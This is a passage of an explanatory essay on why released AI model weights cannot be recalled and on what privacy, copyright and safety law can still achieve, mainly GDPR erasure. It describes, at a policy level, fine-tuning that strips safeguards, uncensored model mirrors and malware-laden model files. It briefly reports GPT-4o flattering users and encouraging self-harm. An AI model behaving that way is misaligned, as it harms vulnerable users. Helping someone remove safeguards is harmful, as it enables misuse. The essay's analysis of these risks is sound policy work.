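# The irreversibility of releasing AI model weights: privacy, copyright and safety law

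## What does it mean to release model weights?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights and run the model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and other people use it only through a hosted service such as a chat app. Once other people have copies of a model's weights, neither the developer nor a court can ensure that every copy is deleted. Yet several areas of law have remedies that assume what was released can be taken back. Privacy law lets people demand that a company erase their data, copyright law lets owners demand the removal or destruction of infringing copies, and safety law lets authorities order dangerous products withdrawn from sale and recalled from buyers.

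### Weights and the machines that run them

A language model computes its output from its input through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the fixed numbers used in those operations, and they are set during training. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes them as billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm adjusts while the model processes vast amounts of text, until the model can predict and produce similar text. The trained weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who has the files can copy them exactly.

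Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is among the largest open-weight models. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on an ordinary two-terabyte hard drive. Running the model is much harder than storing it, because the computer must keep all the weights in fast memory at once. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends using 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model about a seventh the size of Kimi K3, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. People who cannot buy such hardware can rent it.

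Most open-weight models are far smaller. Solaiman and colleagues mention an eight-billion-weight version of a DeepSeek model that runs on a personal computer. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than ten billion weights accounted for roughly three quarters of all downloads.

### Hosted and downloadable models

A hosted model and a downloaded one can give identical answers. They differ in who has power over them after launch.

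A developer that releases a model's weights loses the ability to see how people use downloaded copies. Every prompt to a hosted model passes through the host's servers, so the host can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and block users. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own machine, the prompts don't leave that machine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer then can't detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. They wrote the framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

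Releasing the weights also lets other people change the model. Some hosts sell fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data at a small fraction of the original cost, but the host decides what customers may train. Anyone who has the weights can change any of them without asking.

When a host repairs a model, all its users get the repaired version at once. If the weights have been released, however, the repaired version is another file to download, and Tse and colleagues note that the repair works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

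*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's ability to withdraw two of its models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because people would have kept their copies.

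Many people also use open-weight models through hosted services. In that case, the company running the service holds all four powers, and it may have no connection with the developer.

### Why developers release weights

One reason to release weights is that some research on how models work internally requires direct access to them, which hosted services do not normally give. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety studies on a model close to the best of its time. With open weights, outsiders can also look for flaws and biases and check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour.

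Privacy often draws hospitals and banks to released weights, since they can run the model without sending records to its developer. A host can alter or retire a model, sometimes without notice, but a local copy remains available in the version its owner has tested. These users choose released weights partly for this permanence, which also makes recall impossible.

Companies also release weights to compete commercially. Three days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that releasing the weights lets such a company draw on computers that other firms have bought, while still selling its own service. Smaller firms and poorer countries also benefit, because they can adapt a strong model to their own languages and trades without paying to train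 one.

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In the United States, OpenAI and Google publish open-weight families but keep their most capable models closed, and the start-up Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July. Mistral AI is the best-known European developer. Alibaba's Qwen family is the most widely used. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million cumulative downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as for Meta's Llama. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

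### The path of a released model

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to the public in mid-July 2026 through its own apps and programming interface, and promised to release the weights by July 27. In the meantime, Kimi K3 was in effect a closed model, because Moonshot could still monitor it, alter it, or decide not to release the weights.

On July 27 Moonshot AI uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform for AI models. This was the last step that depended on Moonshot alone, though the company could still edit or delete its own page. The licence lets anyone copy, modify, merge and redistribute the files free of charge, with extra conditions for large businesses.

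Once people download a model's weights, the developer can no longer control the copies or know how many exist. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files rather than copies. Lambert and Brand explain that automated systems inflate this count by fetching the same model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and then serves it from its own computers adds only one. Some copies are also distributed elsewhere, such as on the platform ModelScope.

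Other people soon put up mirrors, or full copies. Hugging Face lists one, with all 118 files, under an account other than Moonshot's. This copy would stay up if Moonshot deleted its own page. Hugging Face could remove both, but a developer can also release a model without using a hosting platform. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, noted in a 2024 report that Mistral AI had published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, and its designers intended that no single party could control it.

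Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, which lets more people run it because it needs less hardware. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a software company's guide, describes cutting the model from 1.56 terabytes to 594 gigabytes, or from about four and a half bits per weight to fewer than two. In Unsloth's tests, the smallest version's top prediction for the next piece of text matched the original's about 79% of the time, and an 861-gigabyte version's matched about 90% of the time. The smallest version needs about 610 gigabytes of memory, which a very expensive desktop machine can provide. AtomicBot conceded in *kimi k3 gguf* that most people could not yet run its compressed copies, and said it was keeping them partly "as an archival base" for when hardware catches up. People who cannot afford to run a large model today can store a copy and run it once the hardware is cheaper.

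People also make new models from a released one. These derivative models include fine-tuned versions, compressed versions, and merged models, which combine the weights of two or more models. Fireworks AI offers fine-tuning of Kimi K3 as a paid service (*Kimi K3 on Fireworks*). In *Kimi K2.75 Code*, the Hugging Face user freakyskittle merged two earlier Kimi models into one that Moonshot never made. Merging takes so little computing power that people can do it on consumer hardware, and according to *Model Merging* (2026), about 30% of the models on one Hugging Face leaderboard were made this way.

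A model derived from released weights can have derivatives of its own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the rest by compression, and all the later ones descended from just two of those eighteen. The researchers could trace only models that people had published and labelled on that one platform, so private derivatives are missing.

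Finally, other companies sell access to the model. On the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, the blogger Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. They were probably this quick because Moonshot had been preparing the release with outside hosts. One host, Fireworks AI (2026), states that by default it does not log what users of open models type or receive. Possibly, then, neither the developer nor the host has a record of such use.

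Moonshot's technical control over Kimi K3 therefore ended when the first outsider finished downloading it. The company kept its own page, its hosted service and its rights under the licence. It could also publish a better model, and did so with K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5. But K3.1 Pro is a separate download, so its release did not change the copies of Kimi K3 that people already had.

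### What travels with the weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights also downloads any training data the model has memorised. Memorisation is the storing of training data in the weights so that someone can extract it nearly word for word. Suppose a web page with a woman's name, address and telephone number appears many times in the training data. Given her name, a model that has memorised the page will produce her real number, while one that has only learned what such pages look like will produce a plausible but wrong one. A model can memorise a passage from a novel in the same way. The number or passage usually isn't stored in a single place where someone could find and delete it, because the model reproduces it through the joint effect of many weights that also serve other purposes.

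Safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or fail to give harmful help, do not always remain in place after a developer releases the weights. Some are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A host can require these programs, but a person running their own copy can leave them out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. The effects of this training are stored in the weights, so they come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can change them.

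The order of training helps to explain why such changes work. According to Casper and colleagues, models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest phase of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Developers generally teach refusal later, so further training can weaken it while leaving the knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removing them burdensome. They report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also erode safeguards by accident. Users sometimes get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, but the developers can respond by changing the model for everyone.

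### Three senses of "cannot be undone"

People who call a release irreversible may mean that copies of the weights persist, that knowledge of how to build the model persists, or that the release's effects on the world persist. Engineers who have read Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3's design would still know its contents if every copy of the weights vanished. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and those images would remain even if the models were deleted. Beneficial effects last too, such as a research finding that depended on access to the weights.

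Closed models also leave knowledge and effects behind. If a company describes a closed model in a paper, readers keep what they learned, and OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o did not undo the conversations that users had already had. Publishing the weights adds persistent copies, which are also the target of erasure, takedown and recall. From here on, irreversibility means only that no one can ensure that all copies are deleted after release.

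Access to released weights can still be made harder. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when its main distributors stop offering it. NTIA considered a model's size relevant to how well takedown requests work, because large, heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a company can receive the request. Compressed versions that fit on smaller machines make such requests less effective.

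## What happens when released weights are withdrawn?

Withdrawing a model's weights ends their official distribution but does not remove the copies other people already have, so the effect depends largely on what those people do next. Developers and hosting platforms have withdrawn enough models to give some idea of what usually happens.

### WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024 a China-based team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of three language models. The largest was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model that Mistral AI had published a few days earlier. In a description that the hosting company Novita AI reproduces, the team says the largest WizardLM-2 model was only slightly behind one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models in a test of human preferences.

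A few hours later, the WizardLM-2 weights were gone from Hugging Face and GitHub, a software-sharing site. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before release. The board tests whether the model can do harmful things such as create violent or disturbing content, according to a report by The Information that Slashdot relayed. The researchers wrote on X that they had "accidentally missed" this step. They apologised and promised to run the tests and then release the model again, according to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*.

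In those few hours, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that sold access to open models, had put the largest version on its service almost at once and kept it there after Microsoft's deletion, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". On Hugging Face, the user amazingvince offered the smallest version under a permissive licence as *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, and the page had 88 likes by June 2024. Novita AI was still selling access to the largest version in October 2025, a year and a half after the withdrawal.

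OctoAI said the deletion also caused a surge of interest in the model from people who assumed that Microsoft had pulled something toxic, and many of them put up mirrors.

They were probably wrong about the toxicity. OctoAI had the testing company Vijil run the kind of test that Microsoft's team had skipped, using thousands of prompts chosen to provoke offensive answers and a second model to score the replies. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the Mixtral model it was built on. OctoAI had an interest in a good result because it was selling access to the model. The test also covered only offensive language, not other risks such as help with weapons. Still, nothing suggests that the copies did much harm, though Microsoft could not have recovered them even if the model had failed the test.

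No one seems to have counted the copies, or the downloads before the deletion.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two years later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest. On June 12, 2026, the company received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from accessing the models inside or outside the United States.

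The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its other models kept running.

Anthropic could also bring the models back. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government first allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide across Anthropic's services on July 1, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

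If Anthropic had already published the weights, it could have obeyed the same letter by closing its service and deleting its download page, but the models would have kept running on other people's computers. Khawam (2026) draws this contrast in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and concludes that any control after release has to act on something other than the developer.

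The ability to switch a model off also has drawbacks. American customers, whom the directive did not cover, lost access to both models along with everyone else. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic said it believed the order rested on "a misunderstanding". People who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using it after such an order, whether the order was mistaken or justified.

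A developer can also lose the ability to recall a closed model if its weights leak. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights leaked. Anthropic could shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely because it still controlled the weights.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

WizardLM-2 was public for a few hours before it was withdrawn. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway created with funding from Stability AI, was public for almost two years.

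The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of Stanford reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the collection contained many hundreds of instances of child sexual abuse material. He found them partly by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images.

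LAION, the organisation behind the collection, published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the old one. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The Stanford researchers had named an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. It stayed easy to get until the last days of August, when Runway removed it from Hugging Face.

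Runway removed the models after the abuse images were discovered, but it never confirmed that the discovery was the reason. It called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, and did not mention the images.

Runway could delete only its own Hugging Face page for the model. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) notes that Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, had been hosting it too. People had also had almost two years to download the model and build others from it. An earlier removal might have achieved more. Stability AI had once asked Hugging Face to take down the same page, claiming that the model was its leaked intellectual property, but later dropped the request, according to the Hugging Face thread *Legal issue(s)*.

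Anyone whose software fetched the model from Runway's page would have had to find another copy. That is a small obstacle for someone who already knows the model's name and a larger one for someone looking for an image generator for the first time. No one has published figures on how much use of the model fell.

### Removals by hosting platforms

A platform can remove models against their uploaders' wishes. Hugging Face hosts about three million models, and the chipmaker Nvidia is buying the company for $12.9 billion, according to *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026). Hugging Face's rules prohibit content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, an outside archive of such documents, preserves the wording in *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

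In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a model whose page advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same account still offered several other models with their safeguards removed. Other accounts openly offered models for attacks. In July the platform had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and many remained in November. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed that model and not the others.

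The rule itself may be part of the explanation, because it concerns what a model is designed for. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for attacks. One file can then break the rule while another with nearly identical abilities does not, because their pages describe them differently. An uploader may be able to keep a model online by rewriting its description.

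Hugging Face has applied its rules unevenly in other areas. It removed models that imitated the Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but left up similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

Models with safeguards removed have appeared much faster than the platform has taken them down. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) counted more than 6,000 such models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The security company ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads of them in 30 days. Automated systems inflate these counts, so the number of people involved is certainly smaller. Still, removing a single model can hardly have affected the total.

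Sokhansanj found in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that the top 5% of providers of uncensored models accounted for over 60% of downloads. A platform might therefore reduce downloads by closing those accounts, at least until other people uploaded the same files. It is unknown how long that would take.

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned image models that reproduce the likeness of real people, which people had used to make sexual images without consent. In the one large count of re-uploads, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The models were still there more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The count shows that a ban on one platform can move models to another, but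 it does not measure how many people stopped using them because of the ban.

Hugging Face acted faster against malware. In November 2026 the security firm malspark reported five models on the platform whose files contained malware targeting the people who ran them. People had downloaded the models 2,428 times by November 27, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Two days later Hugging Face had disabled all five, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found a file identical to one of them on another hosting service. Hugging Face also could not delete the copies people had already downloaded, although the owners of those copies had every reason to delete them.

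### Mirrors built to survive removal

Some people now copy models so that they stay available after they are withdrawn. The simplest method is to keep the copies on the same platform. The *backups* account on Hugging Face, for example, holds copies of other developers' models, including a DeepSeek model with 685 billion weights. Its owner asks Hugging Face not to delete the account and argues that, because of how the platform stores files, the copies should take up no extra storage. As with the mirror of Kimi K3, Hugging Face could remove these copies along with the originals.

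File-sharing networks avoid that weakness. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes a members-only BitTorrent site that made its catalogue publicly viewable. Its stated aim is to keep open models available for longer than the platforms that host them. At the end of November 2026 the catalogue had 33 entries, totalling about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of them were models altered to stop them refusing requests. Every original was still on Hugging Face, so the site's members were preparing for removals that had not yet happened.

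The catalogue is tiny compared with Hugging Face's three million models, and the site's reward system suggests that some of its models could be lost. Members earn four times the usual credit for sharing a model when the network has only one copy. A file on BitTorrent remains available only while someone who has it stays online to share it, so a model that few people wanted may disappear altogether once its developer deletes the page. No one can guarantee that it will, however, and popular models are the least likely to disappear.

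Demand for backups seems to grow with each withdrawal. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, one user told others to back up whatever they depended on, saying that Microsoft had removed two more of its models. AI-Radar describes a new peer-to-peer program that lets users recirculate models removed from Hugging Face. If such tools spread, future withdrawals will be less effective.

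### What withdrawal achieves

After a few hours online, WizardLM-2 could no longer be recalled. Withdrawing a model can still reduce the number of people who use it.

Withdrawing weights probably stops many casual downloads. Most people get a model from its best-known page, and some will take a different model if that page is gone. This is plausible because downloads are concentrated among a small share of providers. The surge of interest in WizardLM-2 after its removal is a reason for doubt, though a quiet removal like Runway's may not have the same effect.

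The remaining copies are also harder to find and to trust. Two of the WizardLM-2 copies had names that someone searching for Microsoft's model might have overlooked. Someone who finds a copy on a stranger's page has to decide whether it has been altered, and the malware found in November shows why that matters. The BitTorrent site publishes a fingerprint of each file, which the forum post's author could check against the originals on Hugging Face. That check is harder once the original page is gone, unless someone has kept a trustworthy record.

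The loss of hosted services could matter more for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. But a developer's withdrawal does not oblige other hosts to stop offering the model. OctoAI kept offering WizardLM-2 after its withdrawal, and Novita AI was selling access long afterwards. An authority that wanted to end such services would have to approach the hosts directly.

A developer who withdraws a model also warns lawful users that something may be wrong with it. A company with a legal department may drop a model when its developer withdraws it, and a person who learns that a file contains malware will delete it. The warning works only if the developer gives the reason. Microsoft's researchers did so within hours, whereas Runway's statement gave users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 no reason to stop using it. The warning has no effect on people who want a model for its lack of safeguards.

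No one appears to have measured any of these effects, although some of the data exist. *Economies of Open Intelligence* assembled weekly Hugging Face downloads for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. A researcher could use such data to compare downloads of a model before its removal with downloads of its re-uploaded copies afterwards. Stable Diffusion 1.5 would suit this better than WizardLM-2, which was online too briefly to provide a baseline. The comparison would still omit BitTorrent, other platforms and copies people already had.

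## What can the right to erasure achieve once weights are public?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people a right to have organisations erase data about them. Someone whose home address a released model has memorised can use this right against the developer and other organisations that run the model. A successful request can keep the address out of later versions and the answers that well-known services give. It does not remove the address from copies whose holders nobody can identify. For those copies, the GDPR requires a developer only to make a reasonable effort to pass the request on.

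### Are weights personal data?

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A language model's training data nearly always include personal data, but regulators and scholars disagree about whether its weights do. If the weights contain none, the right to erasure does not apply to them.

Data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark have argued that AI models don't contain personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) summarises their reasoning that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations, and that the model learns only how fragments of words tend to go together. The Danish authority compared models to statistical reports, which draw on personal data but contain only aggregate conclusions. In the Hamburg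 authority's view, people can still demand the correction or erasure of what a service outputs, but they have no claim against the model itself. On this view, they can demand little from a developer that publishes weights and runs no service.

Nolte and colleagues disagree. They argue that the format of information makes no difference under the GDPR, since a JPEG file can be personal data even though nobody can see a face in its code. They also argue that a model differs from a statistical report because a user can type in a name and get back details of that person, and that even inaccurate details can identify someone. They edited GPT-J, a small open-weight model, to name Macron instead of Trump as president of the United States, and they take the result as evidence that the weights store personal data. The edit only partly worked, because the model still answered "Trump" when they rephrased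 the question. The experiment also concerned one of the most written-about people in the world, so it is weak evidence of how much a model retains about private individuals.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats such a model as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone extracts data about a person in the training set directly from the model and that a user obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

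Publishing the weights makes this test harder to pass. The EDPB notes that a regulator might reach different conclusions about an internal model that only employees can use and a public one that an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. Measures that limit a model's outputs may do nothing against someone who extracts data directly. Resistance to attacks during testing is evidence only about the attacks that the developer tried. A model could therefore pass on the day of its release and fail two years later, when researchers have found a better attack and copies are already in circulation.

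The case-by-case test seems sounder than the view of the Hamburg and Danish authorities. A model that returns a private person's real telephone number when someone types her name holds information about her, in whatever form. But most training text leaves nothing recoverable about any particular person. Many large language models will probably still fall under the GDPR. The French data protection authority, CNIL, considers in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that models trained on public sources generally contain extractable personal data, especially about public figures.

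### What the GDPR requires of a developer

Under Article 17(1) of the GDPR, a person can demand erasure on several grounds, for example if the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data are processed, had no lawful basis for using the data. A person can also object to the processing, and the controller must then erase the data unless it has overriding reasons to keep them. Developers that train on web pages usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent but gives people this right to object. Many requests will therefore depend on weighing the person's interests against the developer's. The regulator CNIL accepts in *The legal basis of legitimate interests* (2024) that the benefits of open release should be included in this weighing, provided that the developer adopts safeguards.

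Article 17(2) applies when a controller has made personal data public, as a developer does by publishing weights that contain such data. The controller must take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the person wants them to erase their copies. This is a duty to inform, so a developer can fulfil it even if no recipient deletes anything.

Article 19 requires a controller to notify each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It suits a developer that has given its weights to a few known partners. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) sort a developer's duties by how it offers its model. A developer that only hosts a model has to correct one copy. One that supplies it to selected customers must notify them under Article 19, and one that publishes it must take the reasonable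 steps in Article 17(2). They consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone who has downloaded a public model, and note that Meta's Llama models have had more than a billion downloads.

Article 17(2) covers erasure but not rectification, the right to have false data corrected. If a public model makes false statements about someone, that person may therefore do better to ask for erasure than correction.

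Under Article 11, a request can fail before any of these duties arise. If a controller shows that it can't identify the person in its data, most of the person's rights do not apply unless they supply information that makes identification possible. This could cover many models, because engineers can't search weights for a name as they would a database. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that the article is a potentially dangerous loophole if regulators read it too broadly. CNIL accepts the argument in principle, but expects developers to tell people what information would help and warns that the argument is valid only for the current state of the art.

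According to the EDPB, a company that deploys someone else's model must also be able to show that its own processing is lawful. Nolte and colleagues go further and count uploading, downloading, storing and fine-tuning a model that contains personal data as processing. If they are right, a person can send the same erasure request to any company they know keeps a copy.

### The Proximus ruling

In October 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *Proximus* (C-129/21), a case about a chain of copies. Proximus, a Belgian telecommunications company, published telephone directories and supplied subscribers' details to other directory publishers. A customer of Telenet, another operator, asked Proximus to leave his details out. Proximus did so, but published them again after Telenet sent an update that did not mark them as confidential. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus 20,000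 euros.

The Court treated the man's request as one for erasure. It held that a regulator could require Proximus to tell the operator that had supplied his details, and the publishers that had received them from Proximus, about the request. A regulator could also order Proximus to take reasonable steps under Article 17(2) to inform search engines. Where several controllers rely on the same consent, a person who withdraws it needs to contact only one of them.

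By analogy, a regulator could probably require a developer to contact the hosting platform, the companies that sell access to its model and the makers of well-known derivatives. These parties are easy to find and serve a large share of users. The analogy is weaker for others who downloaded the model. Proximus had a list of the publishers it supplied, and each could delete one entry from a database, whereas a developer has no list of downloaders, who would have no such entry to delete. Developers also seldom rely on consent, so the rule about contacting a single controller may not help someone whose data a developer took from the web.

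### CNIL's guidance

CNIL has given the most detailed account of how a developer should respond to an erasure request. Its guidance of January 5, 2026 begins with finding the person's data. The developer can ask the person for the prompts that produced the data, and should have its own procedure for querying the model. If it still has the training data, it can search it for the person first and then check whether the model memorised what it found. The data may also come from another component, such as a web search attached to a chatbot, in which case the request should go to whoever added that component.

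Once the developer has confirmed the problem, CNIL considers the most effective remedy to be retraining the model after removing or correcting the data in the training set. The developer may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. The GDPR normally allows one month for a response and up to two more for complex or numerous requests. If the next training run falls after that deadline, CNIL suggests using output filters in the meantime.

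The developer then has to provide users with the updated version, if necessary under a contract that allows them to use only a regularly updated one. Whether such terms are enforceable against people who download public weights is a separate question. CNIL also advises developers to announce updates widely and to encourage anyone with an earlier version to delete or replace it.

That last piece of advice concerns the copies that matter most here, those held by strangers. CNIL recommends only encouragement and does not suggest that a developer can make them delete their files.

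Retraining also requires the developer to have kept its training data. CNIL says elsewhere in the guidance that a developer that cannot identify people in a training set need not keep the set just to answer their requests. A developer that has deleted its training data may therefore be acting lawfully but be unable to retrain the model, which is the best remedy.

The other obstacle is the cost of retraining. Nolte and colleagues put the energy cost alone of training a language model at up to several million dollars. CNIL weighs the cost of a remedy against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure would do. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another, a model built for insurers reveals how an insurer settled one person's claim, and the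 developer must in principle offer a solution. Grasshoff and colleagues cite a stricter view from Juliussen and co-authors, who argue that people can demand full retraining because no other method comes with a theoretical guarantee.

Few regulators are likely to order a company to retrain a very large model for one person. It is more realistic for developers to leave the person's data out of their next model, since many train new ones every few months anyway. The person then has to wait, and the old model remains in circulation.

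### Why filters fail for released weights

Where retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filters that detect and remove or disguise personal data in a model's output. It prefers general rules to a list of people who have objected, because the developer would have to keep the list secure and attackers might work out from the filter's effects who is on it. It accepts filters as a response only if the developer shows that they are effective and that users can't get round them.

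A developer cannot meet that condition when someone runs the weights without the filter, because the model will give the same answers as before. CNIL acknowledged in an earlier analysis, *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, that filters are sometimes missing from open models and that users can remove them. It concluded that the developer might have to retrain the model and update the published version, unless this would disproportionately infringe other rights and freedoms.

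This leaves a gap in the guidance for open-weight models. CNIL offers filters as an alternative when retraining is too expensive, but filters don't work on local copies, and retraining is still too expensive. The developer can end up filtering its own service and leaving the published weights unchanged. Cheaper methods of changing a trained model might close part of the gap if they prove reliable, and CNIL warns developers that they may later have to grant requests they can now refuse.

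The earlier analysis also suggests ways to prepare before release. A developer can ask for contact details before allowing a download, as Meta has done for Llama on Hugging Face, and can set up a channel that announces changes to the model. It can then contact people who downloaded the model when an erasure request arrives, though it will still miss anyone who gave false details or got the model from a mirror.

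### Tracing derivative models

Correcting one model does not change the models that other people have already made from it. *Open source AI project* (Berkouk and Charles, 2025), by two members of CNIL's AI department, explains that if someone trains a model on personal data and publishes the model, a second model made from it probably contains the data too, and a third made from the second may as well. CNIL has built a tool called Genmod to find these later models.

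CNIL released Genmod in November 2025. A user enters a model's name, and the tool shows which models it was derived from and which were derived from it. According to CNIL's *AI* (2026), which announced an update on August 26, a search through all generations now takes about twenty seconds on average. CNIL also added an English version and now updates the data weekly.

Like the map of Hugging Face by Laufer and colleagues, Genmod misses private and unlabelled derivatives. It also identifies a model's descendants without showing whether they retain what the original memorised. Fine-tuning may have weakened or overwritten that material, so someone has to test each descendant. Even so, a developer that can use Genmod to list its model's published descendants in twenty seconds will find it harder to argue that it could not have passed an erasure request on to their makers.

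Grasshoff and colleagues use the term "models in the dark" for derivative models built further down the supply chain without enough transparency to trace them. Companies usually know only the ones directly before and after them in the chain. A person who complains to one company may get a correction there while models earlier and later in the chain keep the data. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest that published models could come with an update mechanism like the one in ordinary software, but they note that models are very large files and that enforcement would be limited.

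They also describe how removing someone's data from a model can expose that data. An attacker who can compare the model from before and after the removal may be able to infer what was removed, and in some experiments researchers recovered the data with high confidence. A host can reduce this risk by taking the old version offline, but when the weights are public, anyone can keep both versions indefinitely and compare them.

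### A request followed to the end

Suppose that a French company has released a language model and that Claire, a teacher in Lyon, finds that its output includes her home address, which is private, and a false statement that a court convicted her of fraud. Several companies sell access to the model, and it has 146 published descendants, the number Laufer and colleagues found for IBM's Granite 3.1.

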